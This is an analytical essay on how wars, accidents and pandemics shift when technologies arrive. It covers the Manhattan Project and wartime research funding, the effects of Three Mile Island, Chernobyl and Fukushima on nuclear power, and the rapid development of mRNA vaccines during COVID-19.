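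The inventor Ray Kurzweil gave the idea its most elaborate form. He thinks each technology grows quickly, levels off and is replaced by a successor, so that progress as a whole follows a smooth exponential curve, which he extends back to the beginning of the universe. If he is right, a war or a moratorium can affect the growth of a single technology but not the overall curve.

Critics have accused Kurzweil of preaching religion under the name of science, and the date by which Adams expected progress to become infinite has passed without that happening. Still, the weaker claim that most feasible technologies get invented sooner or later is quite plausible, and timing events can still occur if it is true. The example on order already assumes that both A and B are certain to arrive. A smooth overall curve is also compatible with almost any order of particular inventions, because Kurzweil's law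 concerns only the total.

The objection is serious only if it means that the dates of particular technologies barely move, because when one group stops, another soon gets to the same place. Where that is true, as it sometimes is, an event changes the total risk very little, since a two-year shift at a background hazard of 0.1 percent a year changes it by about 0.2 percentage points. Fisher and Severini add that believing this can help make it true, because people who think a technology is coming regardless have a strong reason to race for it. Estimating how far an event moved a technology's date therefore requires finding out, in each case, who else was working on it at the time and how close they were.

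## The Second World War and the early arrival of the atomic bomb

Historians know a good deal about who else was working on the atomic bomb and how close they were. The United States, Britain, Germany, the Soviet Union and Japan all started nuclear programmes between 1939 and 1941, and only the American one, with British help, produced a bomb before the Second World War ended. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, calls this something of a natural experiment because the same project went differently in each country.

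### From fission to the first test

The basic discovery came before the war. In December 1938 the German chemist Otto Hahn found that uranium atoms split when neutrons hit them, a process called fission, and he published the result almost immediately. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had already thought of a neutron chain reaction in 1933 and had kept the idea secret because of its possible military uses. Once fission was public, three other physicists had the same idea within about a week. Szilard tried to keep it secret, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris published in the spring of 1939. On 29 April, four months before the war began, German officials held a secret meeting on fission, and the war office set up a project immediately afterwards.

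The war made the American government willing to spend far more on an atomic bomb. President Roosevelt received a letter about fission from Szilard and Albert Einstein in 1939, but for the next three years a badly run committee oversaw the American work, and the whole programme spent only $15 million. British physicists had meanwhile worked out that a bomb would be much easier to build than the Americans believed. The committee's chairman filed the British report away without showing it to his scientists, and it had little effect until Mark Oliphant, an Australian in the British programme, flew to the United States to ask why nobody had answered. The programme got top priority in September 1942, and over the next three years it spent more than a hundred times as much as in the previous three.

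Much of the urgency came from fear of a German bomb. Wellerstein (2015), in *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?*, finds that this fear peaked among American scientists in mid-1942. That June, the physicist Arthur Compton warned that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, "they should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943". Compton had no intelligence about the German work, but he assumed, correctly, that German physicists were as clever and well informed as his own colleagues. At about the same time, however, the Germans concluded that a bomb would take more effort than they could spare, and stopped giving it priority.

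According to Ord, the American programme cost $1.83 billion, or about $30 billion in 2016 dollars. It employed about 125,000 people at its peak in June 1944, but around 500,000 worked on it at some point because conditions were bad and turnover was high. Only 8 percent of the money went to scientific work. About 60 percent went to Oak Ridge in Tennessee, mostly for plants to separate the rare uranium-235 from ordinary uranium. Nobody knew which separation method would work, so the managers tried several at once. They also built reactors at Hanford in Washington State to make plutonium for a second type of bomb. It is hard to imagine a peacetime government paying for all of these gambles together, but during the war the whole programme cost as much as nine days of American military spending.

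The first test, code-named Trinity, took place in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945 and released the energy of about 22,000 tons of TNT. The night before, Enrico Fermi offered his colleagues bets on whether it would set the atmosphere on fire. Despite the rush to build the bomb, physicists had had time to check at least this step risk. *Planet in Peril* (Bess, 2022) reports that they had studied it three years earlier, and that Hans Bethe, who made the first calculation, was completely certain by the day of the test that the atmosphere would not ignite.

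### A weapon before a power industry

All five countries began work on reactors before they knew that reactors could supply material for a bomb. They wanted to study fission and hoped to use it as a source of power. Without a war, physicists might well have built research reactors first, then power stations, and bombs later or not at all. Instead, the first reactor, which started up in Chicago in December 1942, was a step towards making plutonium. The first nuclear power station to supply a public grid was a small one that the Soviet Union opened at Obninsk in 1954, nine years after Hiroshima.

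The war sped up the bomb far more than the power station, so the bomb came first. If it had sped up all nuclear technology equally, the order would have stayed the same. By the time engineers were designing power stations, three countries had tested nuclear weapons, and much of the expertise belonged to secretive military programmes. Any agreement to keep nuclear energy peaceful would also have required governments to give up weapons they already owned.

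### How late would a peacetime bomb have been?

Historians are reluctant to say when the atomic bomb would have arrived without the war. In an essay on Einstein's role, Wellerstein calls such exercises a bit silly, because history is chaotic and nobody can know what changing one thing would do. He does say that without the British push in 1941 the United States would probably not have had a bomb ready by the summer of 1945, but he gives no date for a world without the war. He doubts that Einstein's letter made much difference, though *Dawn of a Thousand Sun* raises the possibility that without it there would have been no bomb, or at least none so early.

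The bomb might have come even sooner if the Americans had separated uranium with centrifuges. American, British and Soviet teams all ran into trouble with centrifuges and gave them up, but small teams got them working after the war with fairly minor changes. Ord thinks wartime engineers could have done the same if they had not committed so quickly to one basic design, so the hurry may also have caused some delay. Scientific American's *An Alternate History of the Atomic Age* presents the stronger view that centrifuges would have given the Americans a bomb by the spring of 1944, and that another six months of work would have solved the engineering problems "without question". That is too confident, given that teams in all three countries gave up.

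Secrecy also slowed the research. British and German physicists both measured graphite incorrectly and concluded that it would not work in a reactor. The Americans later told the British about the mistake, but the Germans never discovered it and had to rely on heavy water from a Norwegian plant that the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. In peacetime, someone might have published a correction. However, Soviet physicists published the correct result in an American journal in 1940, and the physicists who needed it seem not to have noticed.

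The Soviet bomb gives a rough idea of how long a determined government needed. In 1943 the Soviet programme had about 20 scientists and 30 support staff. It expanded after Hiroshima, helped by spies, captured German uranium and the knowledge that a bomb would work, and tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years later. The Americans had taken three years after committing themselves. A peacetime government without those advantages would probably have needed at least as long after deciding to fund the work. Even a programme that skipped Oak Ridge and made only plutonium would have cost around $700 million at American prices, nearly fifty times what the United States spent before September 1942.

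Ord compares the decision to an auction in which everyone pays and only the winner gets anything. A government could spend a fortune, stop just short of a bomb and get nothing. Without an enemy who might build one first, waiting would have been attractive. A delay of several years therefore seems very likely, and ten or twenty years is plausible, but the evidence does not support a narrower range. Even the experts of the day were poor at predicting when a bomb would be built. Gordin points out in *How Long Until Armageddon?* that scientists, generals and politicians all failed to predict when the Soviet Union would get the bomb, even though they knew by then that one could be built.

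### Carrying on without a rival

The Americans kept working on the bomb long after the German threat had faded. By the end of 1943, British intelligence had decided that the German programme was making no real progress, partly because its leading physicist, Werner Heisenberg, was so easy to track. General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, agreed that a German bomb was unlikely but replied that "we cannot afford to accept it as a final conclusion" (quoted in Wellerstein). Failing to find a programme did not prove that none existed. In February 1944, Secretary of War Henry Stimson told members of Congress that the country was probably in a race with the enemy, but by June he was describing the race in the past tense.

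In November 1944, Samuel Goudsmit, the scientific head of a mission that followed the Allied armies into Europe, concluded from captured documents and interviews that Germany had no bomb and would not get one soon. Groves was not fully convinced until the following spring. The Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, because he felt he no longer had a reason to be there. He was the only scientist to leave for that reason, though he may have had other motives.

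Momentum probably explains much of this. Slow Boring's *The tragedy of the Manhattan Project* argues that American strategy put the defeat of Germany first, so a costly project that could not help with that would never have won approval at the start. But by the time Goudsmit reported, the programme had spent most of its money and largely completed the plants. Finishing the work was comparatively cheap, and Japan was still fighting. The aim shifted gradually from deterring a German bomb to attacking Japan, which had no bomb.

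A mistaken belief about a rival was enough to accelerate the bomb's development, even without a real race. Correcting that belief two years later did not stop the acceleration, since the correction would have had to reach Washington before the money was spent.

### What the war did to research in general

The bomb was one of many wartime research projects. The US government set up the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), under the engineer Vannevar Bush, to pay firms and universities for military research. The OSRD signed 2,254 contracts worth over $9 billion in 2022 dollars. At the height of the war, the government funded the research behind nearly one in eight American patents, more than five times the prewar share.

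Gross and Sampat (2023), in *America, Jump-Started*, used the office's records to measure the long-term effect of its funding. They divided American invention into clusters, each a single field of technology in one county, such as communications in Middlesex County, Massachusetts, where MIT had its radar laboratory. They calculated the share of each cluster's patents from 1941 to 1948 that OSRD funded, then compared patenting in heavily and lightly funded clusters from 1930 to 1970. Before 1940, patenting had grown at the same rate in both groups. By 1970, the most heavily funded clusters were producing 40 to 50 percent more patents a year than clusters with no OSRD funding.

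Later government funding does not explain the gap, which also appears where there was little such funding. The wartime contractors do not explain it either, since most of the extra patents came from other firms, including new ones and some that moved in from elsewhere. But the whole effect comes from the 5 percent of counties that were already the most inventive in the 1930s, and most of it is in electronics, which may have been about to take off anyway. Gross and Sampat answer that the office chose projects for their immediate military use and paid little attention to commercial promise. That makes a coincidence less likely but does not rule one out.

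Some of the growth may also have been invention moving between places, because patenting fell in lightly funded clusters. To see whether the country as a whole gained, Gross and Sampat compared American patents with British and French ones. After the war, American patenting in the most heavily funded fields rose over 50 percent more than British and French patenting did, relative to fields without OSRD money. Damage specifically to the British and French electronics industries would distort this comparison, but general war damage should not, because it would have affected both kinds of field.

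The economic historian Alexander Field argues in *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War* (2025) that the war was bad for American productivity. Total factor productivity in manufacturing, the output that factories get from a given amount of labour and capital, grew by 3.05 percent a year from 1929 to 1941, then fell by 1.40 percent a year from 1941 to 1948. Factories had to switch suddenly to unfamiliar products and then back again, shortages interrupted production, and managers hoarded materials. Workers got much faster at making bombers, but most of what they learned was useless once the country stopped making them.

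Field assumes that without the war, productivity would have kept growing as it had in the 1930s. If so, it was about a quarter lower in 1948 than it would otherwise have been. This is a strong assumption, since nobody knows how long the earlier growth would have lasted. The decline itself is also open to dispute. Field (2023), in *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948*, puts it at 5.1 percent a year from 1941 to 1945, but this figure depends on how one values weapons that had no market price. A B-29 bomber cost about three times as much as the older B-24, and there is no good way to tell how much of the difference was better quality rather than inflation. Field therefore relies mainly on comparing 1941 with 1948, two years in which factories mostly made ordinary goods.

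Field's account is compatible with Gross and Sampat's, because a few technologies can advance quickly while manufacturing as a whole falls behind. That combination changes the order in which technologies arrive. Crooked Timber's blog post *War and technological progress* (2015) also argues that the war sped up the application of science from the 1920s and 1930s, which led to penicillin, nuclear energy, computers and jet aircraft, at the expense of new science. Some readers disagreed. One argued that wartime development cost far more than basic research ever had, so most of the resources for it must have come from reduced consumption and postponed investment. Another thought that governments normally spend too little on science, so a war brings spending closer to the right level.

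The war sped up some technologies much more than others and set some back. Penicillin, discovered by Alexander Fleming in 1928, went from a laboratory curiosity to millions of doses, so the war brought forward a protective technology as well as a dangerous one. MIT said in 1946 that five years of work on radar had "advanced knowledge in its field by 25 years", though MIT had run the main laboratory and so was judging its own work. OSRD gave advanced rockets a lower priority than the atomic bomb because it saw them as weapons for a future war. Germany put rockets ahead of the bomb. It fired V-2s at London from September 1944 but never got a reactor to sustain a chain reaction. Germany also lost ground in computing because Allied bombs destroyed Konrad Zuse's early machines and he could not resume his work for years.

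### From two bombs to tens of thousands

The bombing of Hiroshima showed other governments that an atomic bomb was possible and that money spent on developing one would not be wasted. The Soviet Union expanded its programme immediately. After the first Soviet test in 1949, President Truman ordered work on the far more powerful hydrogen bomb. The United States tested a hydrogen device in 1952, and the Soviet Union had its own within three years. Wartime work on other technologies contributed to this arms race. The US Army had ordered ENIAC, an early electronic computer, to calculate artillery tables, but it was finished too late for the war and was used for hydrogen bomb calculations instead. Both countries also put German rocket engineers to work and used their designs. The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in 1957. By the mid-1980s, the world had roughly 70,000 nuclear warheads.

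An arms race speeds up technology because each success gives the other side a reason to hurry and evidence that the effort will pay off. Bess argues that such competition pushes caution and openness aside, since each side expects to be at the mercy of the other if it holds back. In 1942 the United States was racing Germany, which had largely dropped out. After the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, the United States had an active rival, and it was much harder for either side to stop.

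How much risk the early start added depends on what ends the danger. Suppose the Second World War brought nuclear arsenals forward by ten years, and the danger ends on a date unrelated to when it began. On Toby Ord's estimate of 1 in 1,000 per century, the early start then added about a 1 in 10,000 chance of a nuclear war from which humanity would never recover. The early decades were probably more dangerous than that average, and the added chance of a nuclear war from which humanity would eventually recover is much larger. But if countries need a certain number of years to learn to manage nuclear weapons safely, the danger would also end sooner, and the early start may have added very little risk.

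The war hastened the atomic bomb, but it also left the United States and the Soviet Union as the two dominant powers, facing each other across a divided Europe. Some of the danger of the Cold War would therefore have existed even if the bomb had come in 1955.

### Would a peacetime bomb have been safer?

The early arrival of the atomic bomb may not have made nuclear catastrophe more likely. In 1945 only one country had the bomb, its few weapons were fairly small, and nobody could retaliate. The attacks on Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed well over 100,000 people and showed everyone what nuclear weapons do. If several countries had instead built the bomb in secret in the 1950s, its first use in war might have involved hydrogen bombs and an enemy able to strike back. Leaders who had not seen what the bomb does to a city might also have been more willing to use it.

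Without the war, more countries would probably have gained the ability to build a bomb. Much of the American programme's scientific talent had come from Europe, because Hitler drove many Jewish scientists into exile. Without Hitler, they might have stayed in Germany, Italy and Hungary, where they would have published freely. Niels Bohr, for one, thought scientific openness mattered more than national disputes. Several countries might have had power reactors, and therefore plutonium, before any of them had a bomb. The uranium route to a bomb would also have been far cheaper if engineers had taken the time to perfect centrifuges, which turned out to be about fifty times as efficient as other ways of separating uranium.

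The least plausible part of this scenario is several governments paying for the bomb at about the same time. Without a war, each would have faced the same costly gamble, and the American committee had decided by early 1941 that a bomb was unlikely to come soon. One country would probably have gone first, and the others would have followed once they knew it could be done, much as happened after 1945. They might have followed faster, though, if they already had reactors and trained engineers.

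A slower start would also have left time to negotiate before anyone had an arsenal to give up. Governments might have wasted that time, and inspectors would have had trouble telling a power programme from the early stages of a weapons programme. But governments give up less when they agree not to build a weapon that nobody owns than when they agree to destroy one, and after August 1945 the easier agreement was no longer possible.

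## Nuclear power accidents and the slowing of a technology

Civilian nuclear power grew out of the wartime bomb programmes and spread quickly in the 1960s and 1970s. Building then slowed almost to a stop in most rich countries. Three accidents probably contributed to the slowdown, at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine in 1986 and Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in 2011. They are the usual explanation for it, but their effect was probably smaller than a comparison of before and after suggests, because American orders had collapsed before the first of them.

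### The direct harm

At Three Mile Island, an equipment failure and operators' mistakes caused a reactor to lose its cooling water, and part of the core melted. *The effect of TMI on the electric grid* (Poberejsky and Gex, 2024) reports that official investigators found no injuries. People living nearby received on average less radiation than they would from natural sources in two days. The highest dose outside the plant was about the same as the dose from two mammograms.

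Chernobyl was far worse. Explosions destroyed the reactor, and a fire released radioactive material for about nine days. About 30 workers and firefighters died within months, and a group of UN agencies later projected up to 4,000 eventual deaths among the most exposed people. Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* (2016) puts the evacuated area at 3,110 square kilometres.

The Fukushima accident followed an earthquake and tsunami that killed around 20,000 people. The tsunami flooded the plant's backup generators, and three reactors melted down, releasing roughly a tenth as much radioactive material as Chernobyl. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, report no deaths directly attributable to radiation, though Japan's government has accepted that radiation caused one worker's fatal lung cancer. They cite a projected 130 eventual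 deaths from radiation and 1,232 deaths from the evacuation. The Onagawa plant, which was closer to the earthquake, shut down safely behind a sea wall more than twice as high as Fukushima's.

### Reactor building before and after

American utilities placed their last reactor orders in 1978, the year before Three Mile Island. *The Uncertain Financial and Economic Future* (1984), by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, calculates that they had by then cancelled about 110 of the 246 gigawatts of nuclear capacity they had ordered. (A large reactor produces a little over one gigawatt.) The number of working reactors still rose until the late 1980s, as utilities finished plants they had already started. According to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in the USA*, nobody began building a reactor in the country between 1977 and 2013.

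*The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (Makarin, Qian and Wang, 2024) reports that the world had 363 working reactors in 1985, 294 of them in democracies. Before Chernobyl, the average democracy with a nuclear industry added about one reactor a year. Immediately after the accident, it added less than one every two years, and eventually almost none. After Fukushima, Japan suspended operations at all 54 of its reactors, and Germany closed eight of its 17 within months.

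### How many reactors are missing?

Makarin and colleagues estimate Chernobyl's effect using data from 34 countries that have built nuclear plants. They compare each country's yearly growth in working reactors before and after 1986, assuming that the earlier pace would have continued without the accident. In their main estimate, growth fell by 0.3 reactors per country per year, which amounts to 389 fewer reactors across the 34 countries over 38 years. Adjusting for differences in national income raises the fall to 0.68 a year, which by the same calculation would mean about 880 fewer reactors, twice the number now operating worldwide.

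To estimate the loss of life, they used satellite data to measure how much the air in nearby cities improved when a nuclear plant opened. They calculate that each plant saves about 816,000 years of life and that the slowdown therefore led to the loss of 318 million years. They warn against taking this figure literally. It is probably too high, because the calculation multiplies a number of reactors by the benefit of a whole plant, and many plants have several reactors.

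A more basic problem is that reactors open years after they are ordered. Most reactors that opened in 1987 were ordered in the 1970s, and if a utility stopped ordering them after Chernobyl, the drop in openings would usually have come in the mid-1990s. An accident can reduce openings sooner by delaying unfinished plants, and Qian (2023), in *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment*, attributes much of the slowdown to such delays in democracies. But construction starts worldwide had peaked in 1976, so completions were bound to fall in the second half of the 1980s anyway.

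Poberejsky and Gex use a different method, a synthetic control, to study Three Mile Island. They weight a combination of other countries to match America's reactor building before 1979, then use its later building to estimate what America would have built without the accident. On this basis, the United States has about 200 fewer reactors than it would have had. The method accounts for worldwide trends, but it can still count an American slump with other causes as an effect of the accident. In 1979 the country was still finishing reactors ordered before 1974, so its construction record did not yet reflect the weakness in new orders.

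Makarin and colleagues extrapolate the earlier trend and attribute 173 unbuilt American reactors to Chernobyl. Most of these must be the same reactors that Poberejsky and Gex attribute to Three Mile Island, and the two accidents cannot each be fully responsible for them. Some would not have been built even without either accident.

### The decline before 1979

Koomey and Hultman make most of the case against blaming Three Mile Island for the slowdown in nuclear power, in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause...* (2011). About 40 percent of American reactor cancellations came before 1979, and utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973. In the second half of 1974, they postponed about half of their nuclear projects, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*.

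The main reason was that people used less electricity than utilities had expected. Demand grew by 7.1 percent a year from 1960 to 1972, fast enough to double in ten years. From 1973 to 1982 it grew by only 2.6 percent a year, or about 29 percent in ten years. Utilities like to have 15 to 20 percent more capacity than peak demand requires, but from 1975 to 1984 they had at least 30 percent more. Interest rates also reached about 20 percent around 1980, which especially raised the cost of plants that took a decade to build and earned nothing until they were finished.

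Costs were also rising before the accident. In 1982 dollars and without interest, a typical plant cost $430 per kilowatt if completed in 1971 and $1,020 if completed in 1978. The median for plants still under construction in 1983 was $1,725. So the cost more than doubled in the seven years before the accident, then rose by about another 70 percent. New safety rules probably account for part of the later increase, but the trend did not get steeper.

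Poberejsky and Gex reply that the type of cancellation changed after 1979. Utilities abandoned 32 partly built reactors between 1980 and 1984, compared with only three before the accident. Abandoning a partly built plant wastes much more money than cancelling an order. Koomey and Hultman also find that plants begun in 1973 and 1974 took unusually long to build, perhaps because they were at an awkward stage of construction when the rules changed. But high interest rates and surplus capacity affected the same plants at the same time.

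A comparison with coal plants partly separates the accident's effect from those of weak demand and financing, since coal plants faced the same weak demand and the same lenders. Utilities cancelled more than twice as many nuclear units as coal units between 1972 and 1983, and they were still planning new coal plants after they had stopped planning nuclear ones. Nuclear power therefore had problems that coal did not. But the accident may not explain the whole difference, because nuclear costs had been rising faster than coal's for years and nuclear plants' longer construction times made high interest rates more damaging.

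The Three Mile Island accident probably ended some half-built projects and made others more expensive, but it can't have stopped many orders in the early 1980s because utilities had no use for more plants. It may have mattered more in the 1990s, when some utilities needed new capacity and chose gas. It is unclear how much the accident influenced that choice.

### Closing reactors that already worked

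The closures after Fukushima are much better evidence, because those reactors were already running profitably. Cost had little to do with Germany's phase-out. In about 2000, the German government planned to close all the country's reactors by 2022, and a later government extended the newest into the 2030s. Within days of the accident, amid large protests, the later government suspended the extensions, and by May it had returned to the 2022 deadline.

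Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, estimate what would have happened if the closed reactors had kept running. They trained a machine-learning model on power-station records, electricity demand, weather and fuel prices to predict each station's hourly output. They then added the lost nuclear output back and used the model to predict how much less the other stations would have produced. On data not used in training, the model explained 61 percent of the variation in hourly output and 93 percent of the variation in annual output, which matters more here.

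From 2011 to 2017, the phase-out reduced Germany's nuclear generation by an average of 53.2 terawatt-hours a year, 38 percent of what it would otherwise have been. Each year, hard coal plants generated 28.5 terawatt-hours more, gas plants generated 8.3 more, and net imports were 10.2 higher. Power plants emitted 36.3 million more tons of carbon dioxide a year, an increase of 13 percent. Jarvis and colleagues accounted for the growth of wind and solar power, and also tested the possibility that Germany would have built less of both without the phase-out.

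An earlier draft put the additional deaths from air pollution at about 1,100 a year, according to the Washington Examiner's *German nuclear phaseout is causing 1,100 additional deaths a year*. At that rate, more than 7,000 people would have died by the end of 2017, several times the combined toll of the Fukushima accident and evacuation. The working paper valued the total cost at $12 billion a year, but the version Jarvis and colleagues later published gives a range of €3 to €8 billion. Reducing the death estimate in proportion to the lowest of these figures still gives roughly 2,000 deaths over the same period.

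This comparison assumes that Germany would have kept the reactors open without the phase-out. Even without Fukushima, another government might have shortened their lives, and some of the older ones would have closed during the 2020s. The accident is best seen as bringing the reactors' closure forward by roughly a decade.

In Japan, the halt also caused deaths by making electricity more expensive. Neidell and colleagues, in *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* (2021), find that when fossil fuels replaced nuclear power and prices rose, people used less electricity, and more of them died in very cold weather than would have died in the same weather at the old prices. The price rise is a useful natural experiment because it came from a distant accident rather than from anything about the households paying it.

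In their earlier research brief, they calculate that these deaths nationwide probably outnumbered those from the accident within four years. That implies more than 300 deaths a year. Pollution from the additional fossil fuels is a separate harm.

Both countries replaced a feared technology, nuclear power, with coal, which kills more people in normal use. Deschenes (2022), in *Out of phase*, suggests that this was politically easy because a reactor accident is visible and frightening, while nobody can trace a particular death from lung or heart disease to a particular coal station. In a 2015 survey, 81 percent of Germans supported the phase-out.

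### From fear to cost

Accidents affected reactor building first through public opinion. In Finland, the share of people with a favourable view of nuclear power fell from 35 to 22 percent after Chernobyl. In *The Electoral Consequences of Nuclear Fallout*, Mehic (2020) compared Swedish municipalities that received different amounts of fallout, allowing for their earlier views on nuclear power. Voters in municipalities with more fallout were more likely to support the anti-nuclear Green Party, which entered parliament in 1988. Rain and wind determined where the fallout landed, so this is stronger evidence of Chernobyl's effect than a fall in national polls. Italy held a referendum on nuclear power in 1987 and had closed all its reactors by 1990.

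Politicians and competing industries responded to the fear. President Carter, who had worked on naval reactors, reportedly told his staff that Three Mile Island was a minor accident but did not say so publicly because of opposition within his own party. Makarin and colleagues find that British MPs sponsored by miners' unions gave more anti-nuclear speeches after Chernobyl, while those sponsored by other unions did not. The miners' MPs did not talk more about health or clean air, which suggests they were mainly protecting coal.

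Political pressure can raise construction costs. In the United States, regulators could change the rules when a plant was half built, forcing workers to redo finished work. *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020) finds that nuclear plants cost more to build in states with stronger environmental politics, but coal plants did not. Many environmentalists of the 1970s preferred coal to nuclear power, at least as a temporary fuel. Much of the extra work came before Three Mile Island, however. By the early 1980s, the labour needed per kilowatt had risen about sixfold over roughly fifteen years.

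Once reactor construction stops, the loss of experience keeps costs high. The energy analyst Charles Komanoff, cited by the Office of Technology Assessment, found that the estimated cost of a utility's next plant fell by 8 to 10 percent for each site it had already built on. A utility with five earlier sites could therefore build for 30 to 40 percent less than a beginner. After a gap of thirty years, almost every American utility and contractor was a beginner again. Two new reactors in Georgia, originally estimated at $14 billion, cost more than $30 billion.

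By slowing construction, fear of accidents also delayed the safer reactors that would have replaced older ones. Engineers estimate that an older design would suffer core damage about 1,000 times per 100 million years of operation, and newer designs between 3 and 60 times. Because democracies built so few new reactors after Chernobyl, they kept old ones running longer.

### Countries that kept building

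France was a democracy with 43 reactors in 1985, and it later got about three-quarters of its electricity from nuclear power. It had little oil, gas or coal of its own, and the government committed to a large nuclear programme after the 1973 oil crisis. A single state-owned company built long series of similar reactors, so local politicians and private lenders had fewer chances to stop them. South Korea also imported nearly all its fuel and relied on a state-owned company, and it had an authoritarian government until 1987.

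Qian's finding that the slowdown was worse in democracies with large fossil fuel reserves fits both cases. A country with coal mines has a ready alternative and an industry that wants to sell it. Distance from the accident mattered less than one might expect. The Kennan Institute, a Washington research centre, observes that countries closer to Chernobyl seem less troubled by its memory. Ukraine, which gets more than half its electricity from nuclear power, kept the last reactor at Chernobyl running until 2000.

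France also shows that a country can lose its skill at building reactors without a serious accident. It had built all the reactors it needed and started no new ones between 1991 and 2007. The next one, at Flamanville, took 17 years to build and connect to the grid. South Korean companies, which kept building reactors at home, completed four in the United Arab Emirates in about twelve years.

### Restarts and new building

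Governments and companies have found it easier to restart closed reactors than to recover the ability to build new ones. Japan had restarted 14 reactors by the end of 2025, including one at Onagawa. In January 2026 the company that owns Fukushima Daiichi restarted its first reactor since the accident, at another site. Nearly fifteen years after the accident, the restarted reactors are still a small share of the 54 Japan had. Germany closed its last three reactors in 2023.

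The undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island reopened in 1985 and ran until 2019, when its owner closed it 15 years before its licence expired. Physics Today lists cheap natural gas and slow growth in demand among the reasons for such closures. In 2024 the owner agreed to reopen the reactor because Microsoft would buy the electricity for its data centres.

Building new reactors is a harder test of the nuclear revival. In May 2025 President Trump signed four executive orders on nuclear power, whose goals include having ten large reactors under construction by 2030. Lovering warns in *When Power Becomes a Liability* that the politics of this revival could turn the public against it. Soon after the orders, Trump dismissed a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission without giving a cause, which raised doubts about the regulator's independence. If faster licensing led to another serious accident,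 the revival could end as the first boom did, and people would have more reason to distrust the industry.

### Effects on later risks

The slowdown made climate change worse. Poberejsky and Gex estimate that Three Mile Island caused 55 billion extra tons of carbon dioxide emissions between 1979 and 2020. This figure is extreme because they assume that, without the accident, American reactors would have become about three times as powerful and nuclear plants would have come to supply 94 percent of the country's electricity. Even so, it equals only about a year and a half of present global emissions. At the usual rate of 0.45°C per trillion tons, those extra emissions would warm the planet by about 0.025°C.

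The missing reactors in Makarin and colleagues' estimate lead to a similar figure. If they had opened at an even rate over the 38 years and each had replaced a gigawatt of coal power, they would have avoided around 50 billion tons of carbon dioxide. If the world is heading for 2.5°C of warming, 0.025°C is 1 percent of it. If the existential risk from climate change is 1 in 1,000, as Toby Ord estimates, and is proportional to warming, the slowdown added about 1 in 100,000 to that risk. The increase could be several times larger, because the danger probably grows faster than the temperature. The deaths from air pollution are a much more certain harm, though they do not threaten civilization.

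Fewer reactors may also have slowed the spread of knowledge and materials useful for nuclear weapons, because a country with a power industry has trained engineers and spent fuel containing plutonium. But reactor construction slowed most in rich democracies, and most of those either had nuclear weapons already or relied on an ally that did. The restraint that mattered most for weapons came from a different event, India's test of a nuclear device in 1974. Vine recounts in *Abridged History of Reactor and Fuel Cycle Technologies Development* that the Ford and Carter administrations turned against separating plutonium from spent fuel after the test.

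The decline of American reactor building may have made nuclear proliferation more likely. A country that sells reactors can demand inspections and limits on what the buyer does with the fuel, and Russia has become the leading exporter. Whether proliferation has become more likely depends on how strict Russia's conditions are and on how many buyers would otherwise have gone without reactors.

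## COVID-19: faster vaccines and delayed research elsewhere

The reactor accidents mostly affected a single technology, while COVID-19 sped up the development of a new kind of vaccine and delayed research in many other fields. A few years later, the vaccine technology became a political target in the United States.

The World Health Organization estimates that the pandemic caused 14.9 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, or about 0.2 percent of the world's population. That makes it a global catastrophe by the lower threshold, but one can assess its effect on technology separately because the deaths and the new vaccines could each have occurred without the other. Governments could have paid for faster vaccine trials in 2015 without a pandemic, and an equally deadly pandemic in 1990 would not have produced mRNA vaccines.

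The vaccines reduced the pandemic's death toll. *RNA vaccine funding cuts threaten decades of scientific progress*, from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, cites an estimate that COVID vaccines of all kinds saved 18 million lives in their first year. The pandemic's effect on later risk, however, depends on what it left behind for the next outbreak.

### From genome to authorization

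Most older vaccines contain a weakened or killed virus, or a piece of one. An mRNA vaccine contains messenger RNA, a molecule that cells use as instructions for making a protein. In the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19, that protein is the spike on the virus's surface, which the immune system then learns to recognize. To target a different virus, a manufacturer changes the RNA sequence and keeps most of the production process.

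China shared the virus's genome on 12 January 2020 (Agarwal and Gaule, *What Drives Innovation?*, 2021). Moderna, an American company that had never sold a product, settled on its vaccine's sequence within two days, and the first volunteer received a dose on 16 March. On 27 July, Moderna began its final trial, with about 30,000 people, and Pfizer and the German company BioNTech began theirs, with about 44,000. Britain authorized the Pfizer vaccine on 2 December. The United States followed on 11 December and authorized Moderna's a week later. The previous record for developing a vaccine was four years, for mumps in the 1960s.

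Much of this speed came from the crisis. Companies normally wait for the results of one trial before paying for the next, and they don't build a factory for a vaccine that may fail. In 2020, companies overlapped these steps and governments took on much of the financial risk. The American government, through Operation Warp Speed, paid for trials and factories before anyone knew which vaccines would work, much as it had once paid for several ways of separating uranium. It also ordered doses in advance, but at below-market prices, so Agarwal and Gaule think the early funding mattered more than the prospect of large profits.

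They also looked at 222 vaccine candidates and found that American and Chinese ones progressed about two months faster than the rest, possibly because of early funding. Pfizer doesn't fit this explanation neatly, because it declined American government money for development and accepted only an advance order, though its partner BioNTech had support from the German government.

Widespread infection also made vaccine trials faster. A vaccine trial can end only when enough participants have caught the disease to show a difference between those who got the vaccine and those who got a placebo. Pfizer's trial reached 170 cases in under four months. At a tenth of the infection rate, it would have needed about ten times as long or ten times as many volunteers. Governments can't buy this advantage for a disease that isn't spreading yet.

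Other parts of the work were done years before the pandemic. In 2005, Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman showed that altering one of RNA's building blocks keeps the RNA from provoking harmful inflammation. Other researchers had found ways to wrap RNA in tiny droplets of fat so that it could get into cells, and work on MERS, an earlier coronavirus disease, had shown how to hold the spike protein in a stable shape. Without these discoveries, more funding could not have produced an mRNA vaccine in eleven months.

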